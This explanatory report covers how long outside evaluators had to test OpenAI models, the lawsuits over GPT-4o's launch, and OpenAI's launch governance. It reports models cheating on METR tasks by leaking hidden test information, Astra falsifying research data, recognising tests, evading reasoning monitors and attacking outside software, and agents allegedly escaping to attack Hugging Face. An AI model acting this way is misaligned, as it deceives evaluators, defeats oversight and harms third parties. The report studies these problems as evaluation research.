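METR's next OpenAI evaluation, of the coding model GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, took two weeks in November 2025. METR published the dates:

- 4 November: METR received an early checkpoint, and a day later a version with visible reasoning.
- 7 November: It received a second checkpoint.
- 11 November: OpenAI told it that the second checkpoint was the final one.
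- 12 November: OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected the results and that METR should ideally run its tests again.
- 14 November: METR sent OpenAI a preliminary report.

METR collected all the results in its report after the warning, except those on the early checkpoint. It published the report on 19 November, so it had at most a week to collect its main results. The first draft came two days after the warning.

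The rush probably did little harm in this case. METR estimated a 50% time horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, compared with 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5, and the new estimate fitted the trend and OpenAI's own results. METR had closely studied a similar model three months earlier and mainly needed to check that nothing important had changed. Five working days would have been much less useful for testing an unfamiliar model.

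### GPT-5.6 Sol: better access, but no firm measurement

METR's list of its evaluations includes no OpenAI model for the next seven months. For GPT-5.5, released in April 2026, miclchen found only one outside testing period. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, tested two checkpoints from 2 to 9 April.

METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol followed on 26 June. OpenAI had given METR access to the final checkpoint, to a "railfree" version without the usual refusals, and to the model's raw reasoning. This access removed several doubts that had affected earlier evaluations. METR knew it was testing the right model, could see what the model would do if it did not refuse, and could read how it reached its answers. METR did not say how many days it had to test the model.

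Even so, METR could not determine how capable GPT-5.6 Sol was. The model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with its standard scaffold. On one task, it hid code in its trial submissions that revealed information about the secret tests METR would use to score it. On another, it extracted hidden source code that set out the expected answer. The estimated time horizon depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated.

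| Treatment of runs with cheating | Estimated 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures, METR's usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | More than 270 hours | Beyond the range METR considers reliable |

This is because METR fits a curve to a model's results, and for a strong model, the point where predicted success falls to half depends on the longest tasks, of which METR has few. If the model reads the hidden answer to a task that would take a person 20 hours, METR can count the run as a failure, which makes the curve fall to half at a shorter task length. If METR counts it as a success, the curve may stay above half for every task in the collection, and METR has to guess where it would fall to half. If METR leaves the run out, it may have no evidence about tasks of that length. In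 all three cases, METR still doesn't know whether the model could have done the task without reading the answer.

Raw reasoning can help testers recognise a cheat, but neither it nor the final checkpoint lets them see how the model would have done on an honest attempt. METR needed tasks without loopholes, and more long tasks. More testing time might have let it close some of the loopholes and rerun those tasks, though METR also thought that the wording of its instructions could affect how often models cheat.

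Seven months earlier, METR had found cheating in 14 of 385 runs by GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. Counting those runs as successes would have raised the model's estimated time horizon by about 40%, whereas counting cheating runs as successes for GPT-5.6 Sol multiplied its estimate by at least 24.

Instead, METR relied on benchmark scores that OpenAI shared and on the long-term trend, so it

 depended partly on OpenAI's own numbers for a question it had set out to test independently. It reasonably concluded from this evidence that the model was not far ahead of its rivals and would not enable fully automated AI research.

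METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents of the model cheating and concealing things inside the company, and that OpenAI had told METR about them. This suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR said it could become more worried if later models misbehaved much less, since they might have learned to avoid detection. It considered this impossible to check in a traditional pre-release evaluation, because evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems.

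### OpenAI's right to review METR's reports

METR's reports on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and GPT-5.6 Sol both open with a note on independence. METR had signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to review and approve each report before publication because OpenAI had shared sensitive information.

According to METR, it had an informal understanding with OpenAI that the company would check only for confidential material and intellectual property. METR did not change its conclusions or tone in response. It could publish anything based only on public information, but OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that drew on private information. METR told readers not to treat its work as "robust formal oversight".

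There is no sign that OpenAI used this right to suppress a finding. But the more private information METR receives, the better its evaluation can be, and the more of that evaluation OpenAI could prevent it from publishing. METR defended the arrangement as a good way to try out this kind of evaluation without the friction of a formal oversight relationship.

### More testing without more days

OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a preview before making it widely available, and said then that testing would continue during the preview. Like the delay to GPT-4o's voice features, this gave OpenAI some extra time for testing without postponing the first launch.

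By 9 July, OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) described the company's testing of safeguards as more intensive than for any earlier release. OpenAI had used over 700,000 GPU-hours, measured in units of Nvidia's older A100 chip, to search automatically for "universal jailbreaks", prompts that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. This figure doesn't show how long people had for testing, since 10,000 A100s could do that much computing in about 70 hours.

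### GPT-6 Astra: three days for Apollo

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. The model could find unknown security flaws in well-protected systems and turn them into working attacks without human guidance. The Next Web (2026) reported that this ability had prompted OpenAI to slow the release. Even so, not every outside tester had long to test the model.

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports that Apollo tested a near-final version for three days, with the model's reasoning visible for two of them. Apollo did a great deal of testing in that time because OpenAI let it run many tests at once. In one test, Apollo placed the model in a simulated research project about the welfare of AI models and checked whether it falsified data. Astra did so in 17 of 10,000 runs (0.17%), whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had done so in 36 of 100. If Apollo had run Astra only 100 times, it would have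 had about a 16% chance of seeing the behaviour at all. Running many tests at once can therefore make up for a short testing period when testers are looking for rare behaviour.

It did not help with another problem, Astra's awareness of being tested. References to being tested appeared in Astra's reasoning in 41% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 51% at the highest, compared with 28% for GPT-5.5 at the high setting. A model may behave better when it recognises a test. Apollo concluded that, because of this awareness and the limited testing time, low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about whether Astra was aligned. Apollo would have needed time to design more convincing tests, since running the same test another 10,000 times would not have changed that conclusion.

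The British AI Security Institute also said its testing time was limited, but did not say how many days it had. It studied whether Astra could evade the systems that monitor its reasoning, and found that the model had become much better at controlling what it wrote in its reasoning and at solving problems without writing anything down. The institute could not complete its tests of Astra working as an agent, so it was less clear how the model would use these abilities in practice.

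In another test, the institute gave Astra difficult hacking exercises in a simulated environment that seemed to have internet access by accident. Astra attacked outside software projects in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention the internet, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. It often considered that the environment might be fake. The institute did not know how much this explained the attacks, and was still running follow-up experiments when OpenAI published the results.

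OpenAI described Astra as better behaved than GPT-5.6 Sol but harder to monitor. METR had warned about a similar combination in June, although this does not show that Astra was hiding anything. Astra's card reports no evaluation by METR, and METR lists no evaluations between those of GPT-5.6 Sol in June and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

In OpenAI's favour, Astra had many outside testers. SecureBio tested its biology knowledge, the security company Irregular tested its hacking skills, and four private firms tried to break its safeguards. OpenAI wrote that some of these firms had worked on several launches and already knew its policies and systems, which should let them start faster. OpenAI did not say how long any of them had to test the model.

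### The windows side by side

The table below covers only outside evaluators. It does not show how long OpenAI's own staff had for testing, which was the main subject of the complaints about GPT-4o. A dash marks a detail missing from the named source.

| Model and release | Evaluator and time | Version tested | Reasoning visible | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR: 7 days with the final version, about two weeks with the series | Early, then final | – | OpenAI's system card |
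| o1, December 2024 | US and British institutes: a "limited period" | Version with faults in tool use | – | NIST |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR: 7 days | Earlier checkpoint | Model does not reason at length | miclchen |
| o3, April 2025 | METR: 15 days, or "three weeks" | Earlier checkpoints | Not before release | miclchen; OpenAI's system card |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR: access 28 days before release, three weeks of testing | – | Yes | miclchen; METR |
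| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR: two weeks | Early, then final | Yes | METR |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio: 8 days | Two pre-release checkpoints | – | miclchen |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | METR: – | Final, and one without refusals | Yes | METR |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Apollo: 3 days | Near-final | For 2 days | OpenAI |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | British institute: "limited" | – | Yes | OpenAI |

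METR's testing time rose from one week to three or four, then fell back to two. Apollo's three days are the shortest period listed, but Apollo and METR do different work, and without Apollo's dates for earlier models it is impossible to tell whether its time had shrunk. The quality of access changed more clearly. From GPT-5 onwards, outside testers often saw the model's reasoning, and METR twice had access to the final version.

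The list of testing windows up to GPT-5.5 may contain errors, because an AI model, Claude Opus 4.6, did the research and miclchen checked only parts of it by hand. The list also leaves out every evaluation whose length the company kept private, and companies may be more willing to publish a long window than a short one.

Anthropic also gave outside testers little time. The British institute had three working days with Claude Opus 4.6 in early 2026. Apollo received its first checkpoint of the model 12 days before the launch and declined to give a formal assessment because it expected the necessary experiments to take a long time to develop. Its decision did not delay the launch, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February without a formal assessment from Apollo.

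### The case for a fixed minimum, and the case against

Steven Adler's proposal for a minimum testing period responded to competition between companies. A company that tests for an extra month on its own gives its rivals a month's lead. If all the leading developers have to wait, none falls behind by being careful. A fixed period would also help safety staff, who could point to a rule instead of persuading executives to delay a release.

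A minimum testing period would also be easy to check if companies published when testers got access. OpenAI's promise of more time after GPT-4o was nearly impossible to check because OpenAI didn't specify how much.

One difficulty with a minimum period is deciding when it starts. METR had GPT-5.1-Codex-Max for two weeks, but the bug made much of the early work unusable. A sensible rule would start the period when testers receive a working version close to the final one, and restart it after a major change. But then every late repair could delay the release by several more weeks, giving the company a reason to leave problems unfixed. Regulators could exempt repairs that make a model safer, though someone would have to judge which ones do.

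Models also differ in how much testing they need. Nineteen days after Astra, OpenAI released GPT-6 Luna, a small, cheap model that scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on every test for the high level of biological risk. OpenAI decided that Luna needed no separate tests for the critical level. That decision seems right. A rule that gave Luna as many days as Astra would waste the time of already scarce evaluators.

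A minimum period that is long enough now may also soon be too short. When OpenAI's experts asked Astra to break into a widely used web browser, it took 29 hours to succeed against a version that lacked some protections, and another 12 to adapt the attack to the official version. That 41-hour attempt would take up more than half of a three-day testing period. As models take on longer projects, each test run takes longer, even if testers can do many at once.

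Finally, delaying a release also delays its benefits. OpenAI argued in its GPT-5.6 system card that the model was better at finding and fixing security flaws than at exploiting them, so early access would let defenders repair their systems before attackers caught up. This argument is fair for cybersecurity but weaker for biological weapons, where defenders cannot just install a patch. It also supports giving defenders the model first, which OpenAI can do through its access programme for vetted security teams while outside testers finish their work.

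These objections count against setting the same minimum period for every release, but they are less convincing against a minimum only for models that are much more capable than their predecessors or cross a new risk threshold. The British institute ran short of time on one of the most important questions about Astra, and even a modest minimum might have let it finish.

### What European and American rules require

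The EU has come closest to setting a minimum testing period. Its July 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI models treats "at least 20 business days" as appropriate for most systemic risks and evaluation methods, according to the passage miclchen quotes from Appendix 3.4. The code is voluntary, but companies that sign it, as OpenAI has, can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act.

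Of the windows in the table, only GPT-5's reached 20 business days (four weeks), counting from METR's first access through the day before launch, and METR did not spend all of them testing. Apollo's three days with Astra fall far short, but that alone does not show that OpenAI broke the code. The quoted sentence does not distinguish outside evaluators from a company's own staff, who may have tested for much longer. The word "most" also allows exceptions, so the 20-day figure works better as a yardstick than as a strict minimum.

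AEF-1, a 2025 standard for outside evaluations, gives the same figure, describing at least 20 business days as "often necessary" for substantially novel systems. This wouldn't apply to small updates, so it avoids some of the problems with a fixed period.

Neither of the main American state laws sets a minimum testing period. New York's RAISE Act requires large developers to have safety protocols and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. California's SB 53 gives them 15 days to report most such incidents. It also requires them to publish a summary of their catastrophic-risk assessments, including outside evaluators' role, by the time they release a new frontier model. A company could meet the publication requirement after a few days of testing.

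However, SB 53 allows California to fine a large developer that fails to follow its own published safety framework. If OpenAI wrote a minimum testing period into its framework, the state could fine the company for not meeting it.

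## What lawsuits allege about GPT-4o's launch date, 2025 and 2026

People who say GPT-4o harmed them or their relatives have cited its short testing schedule in lawsuits, although no law required OpenAI to test the model for a set number of days. Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025 over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. According to the Los Angeles Times (2025), they alleged that Altman had moved up the launch deadline to compete with Google and that this "made proper safety testing impossible".

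In *Raine v. OpenAI First Amended Complaint*, the Raines allege that OpenAI had planned to release GPT-4o later in 2024, but that Altman moved the launch to 13 May after learning in the spring that Google would unveil its new Gemini model on 14 May. They allege that OpenAI compressed months of planned safety evaluation into one week to meet the new date, and that Altman "personally overruled" safety staff who demanded more time for red teaming.

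Seven more suits followed in November 2025, four in Los Angeles and three in San Francisco, according to Crowell & Moring's *California cases to watch in 2026*. They concern suicides and delusions that the plaintiffs blame on ChatGPT. TechCrunch's *Seven more families are now suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's role in suicides* (2025) reported that the plaintiffs also accuse OpenAI of rushing safety tests to beat Gemini. The plaintiffs repeat the claim that OpenAI cut months of testing to a week, according to IBTimes UK's *Lawsuit Claims Sam Altman Rushed GPT-4o To Market Without Proper Testing*.

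### Where the claims about testing come from

The Raines pleaded everything beyond their own knowledge "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for claims a plaintiff believes but has yet to prove. They also sued up to ten employees and ten investors, whose names they did not yet know, for allegedly helping to rush the launch. The complaint's passages on GPT-4o's testing cite no internal OpenAI document, and much of their content had already appeared in the press.

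| Allegation | Support the Raines give | Earlier accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Altman moved the launch forward to beat Google | None | Fortune's anonymous sources gave the same motive for the date |
| OpenAI cut months of planned tests to one week | Unnamed "reports" | The Washington Post reported one week for the catastrophic-risk tests |
| Altman overruled staff who wanted more time | None | Fortune's anonymous source said that Mira Murati refused them |
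| OpenAI planned the party before it knew the model was safe | An unnamed employee | The Post's anonymous source |
| The schedule "squeezed" the Preparedness team | The team itself | The team's unnamed representative, speaking to the Post for OpenAI |
| The launch drove out safety researchers | Public remarks by Jan Leike and William Saunders | Leike did not mention GPT-4o's tests, and Saunders had left in February |

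The Preparedness representative's remark is the best evidence in the table because he was speaking for the company. The claim that OpenAI had planned a later launch is harder to judge. The representative had realised in April that his team would be short of time, but this could have been because Altman had just moved the date or because the date had been set months earlier and the model was late.

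The claim that months of tests shrank to one week is also doubtful, because outside red teamers had started about ten weeks before the launch. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, a report to the OECD, describes their access as lasting "several months before deployment", which somewhat overstates ten weeks.

Whether Altman or Murati refused the extra time matters in court because Altman is a defendant and Murati is not. Both versions could be true if she was passing on his decision, but the Raines cite no evidence that she was.

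The Raines' lawyer, Jay Edelson, said in a post quoted by Gizmodo that the family expected to show a jury that OpenAI's safety team had objected to the release and that Ilya Sutskever had quit over it. If he has such evidence, it would be far stronger than anything in the complaint, which includes only the timing of Sutskever's resignation, the day after the launch.

### How later complaints reused the press

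Kristie Carrier sued in June 2026 over the death of her daughter, Alice. *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the allegations about Google, the single week and Altman. It also says that a tester "involved in the process" called GPT-4o's shortened testing "reckless" and a "recipe for disaster", but the footnote cites an April 2025 Financial Times story in which the tester was talking about o3. The complaint also misapplies to GPT-4o another quotation from that story, about OpenAI having tested more thoroughly when it mattered less.

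The plaintiffs also cite reports that Altman "infuriated" Sutskever by rushing launches. The article they footnote is from November 2023, six months before GPT-4o came out.

These mistakes don't disprove the underlying claim, since the Post's account of the week didn't rely on the o3 testers. But they are a reason not to count each new lawsuit as further evidence. *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the account of the single week and the party almost word for word.

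Carrier's lawyers had some newer material from testimony in Elon Musk's suit against Altman and OpenAI. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports that Murati testified under oath that Altman had wrongly told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board. The report doesn't identify the model. Florida's lawyers describe a similar episode in 2023, before GPT-4o. If both accounts concern the same event, it supports a claim about how Altman treated safety reviews but not the claim that he moved GPT-4o's launch.

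### OpenAI's answers

OpenAI responded to the Raines' lawsuit in court on 25 November 2025. The company called Adam's death "a tragedy" but said that it "was not caused by ChatGPT" and that the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025). The news aggregator Particle summarised the filing as a general denial, with defences including misuse of the product and Section 230, the federal law that shields online services from liability for what others post (*OpenAI Files Court Answer Denying ChatGPT Caused Teen's Suicide*).

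OpenAI told the court that GPT-4o had passed thorough mental health testing before its release, according to the NBC News story *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. This defends what OpenAI tested for, but the Raines complain mainly about how long it tested.

OpenAI's public statements on the litigation do not address the launch date or the length of testing. *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) offers the family sympathy and argues that the complaint used selected parts of the chats that needed more context. *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) asks people to "reserve judgment and allow the facts to appropriately emerge". That is a fair request about the disputed chats, but OpenAI could say when it chose 13 May without revealing anything about a user.

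### Whether more time would have caught these harms

The short testing schedule does not fully support the lawsuits' argument, because the compressed week covered catastrophic risks such as biological threats and cyberattacks, while the lawsuits concern emotional dependence and self-harm. With another month, the Preparedness team would probably have built better scaffolds for the hacking tests and rechecked the persuasion results, but neither would have shown how the model responds to a distressed person who talks to it every day.

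The plaintiffs also blame changes that OpenAI made after GPT-4o's launch, which testing in May 2024 could not have covered. Adam Raine began using ChatGPT regularly in September 2024, four months after the launch. His parents blame, among other things, a February 2025 change to OpenAI's Model Spec, the published rules for how its models should behave. Carrier's lawyers concede that GPT-4o still appropriately encouraged Alice to seek human contact in January 2025, and they blame later updates, including one in April 2025 that OpenAI soon rolled back.

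The Raines' best reply is that the deadline also hurt the work that did concern self-harm. OpenAI published the first Model Spec on 8 May 2024, five days before the launch. The Raines argue that it contained contradictory instructions because OpenAI rushed it. The model had to refuse requests for help with self-harm, but it also had to assume the user's best intentions and, by their account, could not ask what the user meant. On this argument, safety staff could have found the conflict if they had had more time.

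This is plausible, but the Raines give no evidence that the launch date shortened work on the Model Spec. They also argue in the complaint that OpenAI dropped its old rule of refusing to discuss self-harm because it wanted people to keep talking. If OpenAI chose the new rule for that reason, extra weeks might not have changed it.

Their point about the design of the tests is stronger. They cite OpenAI's August 2025 system card for GPT-5, which also reports results for GPT-4o. When testers sent a single harmful message, GPT-4o got a perfect score on requests for self-harm instructions. In tests with several rounds of conversation, its score fell to 73.5%, meaning it failed about one time in four. On the day the Raines sued, OpenAI acknowledged that its safeguards can become less reliable in long conversations.

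The Raines infer that in 2024 OpenAI tested GPT-4o almost entirely with single messages. That probably overstates it, because most of OpenAI's outside red teamers could hold longer conversations with the model. The GPT-4o that scored 73.5% also may not have been the version OpenAI had launched 15 months earlier. Still, the drop is large enough to suggest that longer test conversations could have revealed a problem that single-message tests missed.

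Such a test would have taken time, though perhaps not months. Software can simulate users and run thousands of conversations in parallel, but people must first write realistic ones and decide what a good answer looks like, preferably with clinicians. In February 2026, OpenAI was still describing its simulations of extended mental health conversations as new. Extra days before the launch would have helped only if someone had used them to build such a test.

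Fortune's source said only that GPT-4o's safety staff had pleaded for more time. The Raines allege that the staff wanted it for red teaming, which covers a much wider range of harms than the Preparedness tests. If evidence supports that allegation, the hurried testing would be much more closely connected to the alleged harm.

The families may be able to win without linking the shortened testing to the harm they allege. Two of the Raines' claims rest on strict liability, which depends on whether the product was defective or lacked proper warnings, not on how careful its maker was. The testing schedule matters more to their negligence claims.

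### The state lawsuits

Florida sued OpenAI and Altman on 1 June 2026. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) closely follows the Raines' account, including the moved date and Altman's refusal, but gives no source for either. It cites a July 2024 article on the website Futurism for the quotation about the party. Florida goes further than the families by listing the offer of a dangerous product "without adequate safety testing" as an unfair practice in itself under the state's consumer protection law.

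On 14 October eight more states sued: Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia. They mainly accuse OpenAI of making unfounded claims about safety, particularly to parents (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). They also accuse the company of rushing from one release to the next with too little safety testing. That accusation applies more readily to harm from later updates than a complaint about one week in May 2024 does.

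A deception claim also avoids part of the families' difficulty, because the states can use rushed tests as evidence that OpenAI's assurances were misleading without proving that another month of testing would have prevented a particular death. They would still have to show which assurances were false, and OpenAI promised "rigorous testing" without specifying a number of days.

Texas brought its own consumer protection suit in October. Law360's *Texas Sues OpenAI, Altman Over ChatGPT Safety Claims* describes it as a case about harmful advice and a chatbot addictive to children.

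California's November suit mainly concerns the dangers of testing itself. In the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state alleges that OpenAI ran experimental models in a flawed test environment without proper oversight, and that agents escaped and attacked Hugging Face in July 2026. The state blames a culture that puts growth and "rapid model development" ahead of safety. Iowa makes a separate claim about how OpenAI tests agents. Testing models like these for longer could increase the risk unless the company can contain them during the tests.

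### Where the cases stand

In February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy of San Francisco Superior Court granted a petition to coordinate 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines', and paused them until they had a trial judge, according to MLex's *OpenAI wrongful death lawsuits coordinated in California state court* (2026). On 4 August another judge, Ethan Schulman, approved the lawyers who will lead the plaintiffs' side, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Lawyers filed four more private suits in October and expected them to join the group, which does not include the state suits.

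The evidence made public in the Raines' case consists mostly of Adam's conversations with ChatGPT. OpenAI gave the court the transcripts under seal, and by December 2025 the family had chosen to keep only part of them sealed. The transcripts may help a jury decide what the model did, but they cannot show when OpenAI chose its launch date or what its safety staff asked for. To show that, the plaintiffs would need OpenAI's launch plans from early 2024, or messages in which staff asked for more time and someone refused.

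## Who at OpenAI could delay a launch, and when anyone did

When OpenAI's safety teams were short of time to test GPT-4o in May 2024, they had to take their case to the executives who controlled the launch date. The board of directors could overrule those executives, but no board committee had the job of reviewing launches. OpenAI has since given a committee that job, rewritten its release rules twice, and signed an agreement with California that protects the committee's power. It has also delayed launches on safety grounds, though it is much harder to tell whether safety staff caused any of those delays.

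### The board's Safety and Security Committee

OpenAI's board formed the committee about two weeks after GPT-4o's launch. OpenAI said the committee could at first only make recommendations to the full board. Engadget noted that Altman was a member, so the chief executive was helping to review his own company's decisions.

In September 2024 OpenAI removed Sam Altman from its Safety and Security Committee and gave the committee, along with the full board, the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed (*An update on our safety & security practices*, 2024). Zico Kolter, who runs the machine learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, became its chair. The other members were Quora's chief executive Adam D'Angelo, the retired general Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, formerly Sony's top lawyer.

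This was a direct power over launch dates, which the Preparedness Framework had never given to the safety staff or the Safety Advisory Group. But directors are part-time and depend on what others tell them. OpenAI's leaders brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases. The company also promised it "regular engagement" with representatives of the safety and security teams, which gives staff a way to reach directors without going through the executives they disagree with. That helps only if the meeting comes before the launch, and a tester who learns a few days before a launch that the work won't be finished in time needs a faster route.

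### The release rules after April 2025

OpenAI's second Preparedness Framework left the final decision with the chief executive or his delegate, subject to reversal by the board, but it changed the test for release. Goldman and Kahn reported that OpenAI would now consider releasing a high-risk model if it had taken appropriate steps to reduce the danger. The practical difference is smaller than it sounds, because the first version's limit of medium risk applied after safeguards, so a dangerous model could already be released if it was protected well enough. But safety staff could previously stop a launch by showing that the protected model still scored high, whereas now they have to persuade people that the safeguards are insufficient, which an executive in a hurry can dispute more easily than a score.

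The clause that lets OpenAI relax its safeguards after a rival's risky release further weakens the position of anyone trying to delay a launch, because someone who wants to launch can answer a safety objection by pointing to a competitor. "What really governs their decisions is competitive pressure," Gary Marcus, a longtime critic of the company, told Goldman and Kahn. That overstates what the text says, given the conditions OpenAI attached to the clause.

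The framework is stricter about critical risk, the top level. A model that reaches it requires safeguards during development, and OpenAI committed to halting development until it has worked out what they should be. This rule became relevant in August 2026.

By then OpenAI had a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 and written to satisfy California's SB 53 and the EU's code of practice. In it, the company commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risks exceed acceptable levels. OpenAI also says it has treated models as crossing a danger threshold when it could not rule out that they had. That practice could give safety staff a good deal of leverage, since an unfinished test would be a reason to wait.

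But OpenAI presents this as a precaution rather than a duty. The document also sets no minimum testing period for California to enforce. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition of critics of OpenAI's corporate restructuring, considers the document a watered-down version of the Preparedness Framework. On outside testing, for example, OpenAI says only that it "may solicit and obtain input".

### The agreement with California

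The committee's power acquired some legal backing in October 2025. OpenAI was turning its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, a company that has a social mission as well as shareholders, and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to object. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) records what OpenAI agreed to in return. Four of the terms concern launches:

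- The committee belongs to the nonprofit that controls the corporation, and a contract gives it "an effective approval right" over the corporation's actions on safety and security.
- It can halt a release even where OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.
- On safety and security issues, the corporation's directors may consider only the mission, and not the financial interests of stockholders.
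- The committee's chair may not be a director of the corporation, but can attend its board meetings and receives the information its directors get.

The second term would have mattered most for GPT-4o. The model scored medium, the highest rating at which the framework allowed a launch, so staff who wanted more time had no rule to cite. A committee with this power could have delayed the launch simply because the tests were too rushed. Under the third term, directors could not properly refuse a delay in order to beat Google to an announcement. But that term binds only directors, and executives normally choose launch dates.

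Most of this predated the agreement, which describes the approval right as consistent with existing practice and refers back to a board resolution of September 2024. The agreement's main effect was to make the power harder to remove without outside notice, because the nonprofit must tell the attorney general in advance of any material change. Robert Bartlett, a law professor at Stanford, told KPBS (2025) that the committee is meant to have a "pretty active role" under the deal.

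It is unclear whether the committee can play that role. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the committee has its own staff. OpenAI has also not published the contract that sets out the approval right, so outsiders don't know what counts as a safety and security decision. The right presumably covers the release of a new flagship model, but it may not cover an update to an existing one or a decision to give testers one week instead of three.

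When the corporation was formed, every director of the nonprofit except Kolter also sat on the corporation's board. OpenAI agreed to have a second nonprofit-only director within a year. On 9 September 2026 it appointed Paul Christiano, who had founded ARC, the nonprofit that tested GPT-4 before its release. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of how the company has kept the agreement, counts this as meeting the requirement about six weeks before the deadline, and suggests that the uproar over OpenAI's safety practices explains the timing. California's version of the agreement calls for a "current" director to serve only on the nonprofit's board, a description that does not clearly fit a new appointee. Delaware's version, in Delaware News' *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025), requires only that there be two such directors.

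Christiano has experience from ARC's work on GPT-4 of testing a model with limited access and without the final version. But he and Kolter are only two of 11 directors, and the other nine have duties to the corporation too. He joined the board six days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, so his appointment can't explain any earlier delay.

### Six decisions, 2024 to 2026

The table lists the decisions about which some information is public, because knowing who had formal power to delay a launch isn't enough to know what happened when a deadline approached. One of these decisions, the August 2026 pause, applied to training rather than a launch.

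| Decision | Did the launch date move? | Did the product or its safeguards change? | More time for testing? | Who decided, as far as is public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | No | OpenAI had an earlier version in reserve and held back voice | Only for voice | Murati and other leaders |
| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | No | OpenAI withdrew it within days | No | Unnamed leaders |
| Open-weight model, July 2025 | Yes, by about three weeks | Unknown | Yes | Altman announced it |
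| Training pause, August 2026 | Not a launch | Stricter security and monitoring | Yes, for smaller training runs and tests | Altman and the company announced it |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Probably, by an unknown amount | Stronger safeguards | Yes, though Apollo had three days | The company |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | Yes, OpenAI withheld it | – | – | The company |

One anonymous source told Fortune that safety staff asked for a later launch date for GPT-4o and an executive refused. No one has described the same happening with the other five.

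### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025, nine days after launching o3, OpenAI released an update that caused GPT-4o to flatter users and endorse their doubts, anger and impulses. It began withdrawing the update three days later. In a public account of what went wrong, the company acknowledged that before the launch some of its expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

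The new version did well in automated tests and in trials with a small number of users. OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. A few testers were vaguely uneasy about the new version, but OpenAI's leaders weighed this against the good results and decided to launch. The company later called this the wrong decision.

It isn't clear that a longer testing period would have helped. The testers noticed the problem in time but couldn't measure it, so their concern carried less weight than the user trials. With more days, someone might have built a test for flattery, but only if they had thought the hunch was worth the effort. The case weighs against the view that time is the main thing safety staff lack.

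The April 2025 launch is a slightly unfair test of testers' power to delay a release. Testers often feel that something is a little off, and a company that stopped every time would release very little. OpenAI acknowledged in its account that it should have paid more attention, and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future launches even when the metrics looked good. On paper, this gives testers' judgement more weight than it had in April 2025. OpenAI has not published an example of a launch blocked for this reason.

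### The open-weight model of July 2025

Three months later, OpenAI did delay the launch of gpt-oss, a model whose weights anyone can download. On 11 July 2025, with the launch due the following week, Altman wrote on X that the company was delaying it to run additional safety tests and review high-risk areas. He did not know how long this would take. OpenAI released the model on 5 August.

Altman said OpenAI moved the date to give people more time to look for problems, and he mentioned no alarming result. GPT-4o's safety teams had reportedly asked for more time and not got it. He said the extra caution was needed because the company could not take the weights back once people had downloaded them. With ChatGPT it is tempting to launch first, because OpenAI can fix a problem after the launch, as it had just done with the April update.

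The extra time fits the second framework, which suggests fine-tuning tests for models released this way. When OpenAI released gpt-oss, it reported that even a version fine-tuned to be as dangerous as it could make it in biology and hacking had not reached the high level.

Safety may not have been the only reason for the delay. OpenAI had already delayed the model once, in June, when Altman said that the researchers had done something unexpected and needed more time. In July Aidan Clark, an OpenAI research leader, wrote that the company wanted to be proud of the model in every respect, which could cover quality as well as safety. Delaying a free model that earns no subscriptions also costs OpenAI less than delaying a flagship. Altman's explanation may still be true, but the case is a poor guide to what OpenAI would do with a product it was counting on.

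### What prompted the training pauses of 2026

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it planned to release. In this stage of training, a model attempts tasks and receives rewards for success. OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. Fortune (2026) reported that this was the first time OpenAI had paused part of its development in response to safety concerns.

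OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two main reasons: the attack on Hugging Face in July and preliminary evidence that Astra might have critical hacking ability. The company added that rapid progress in its own research had made the work more urgent.

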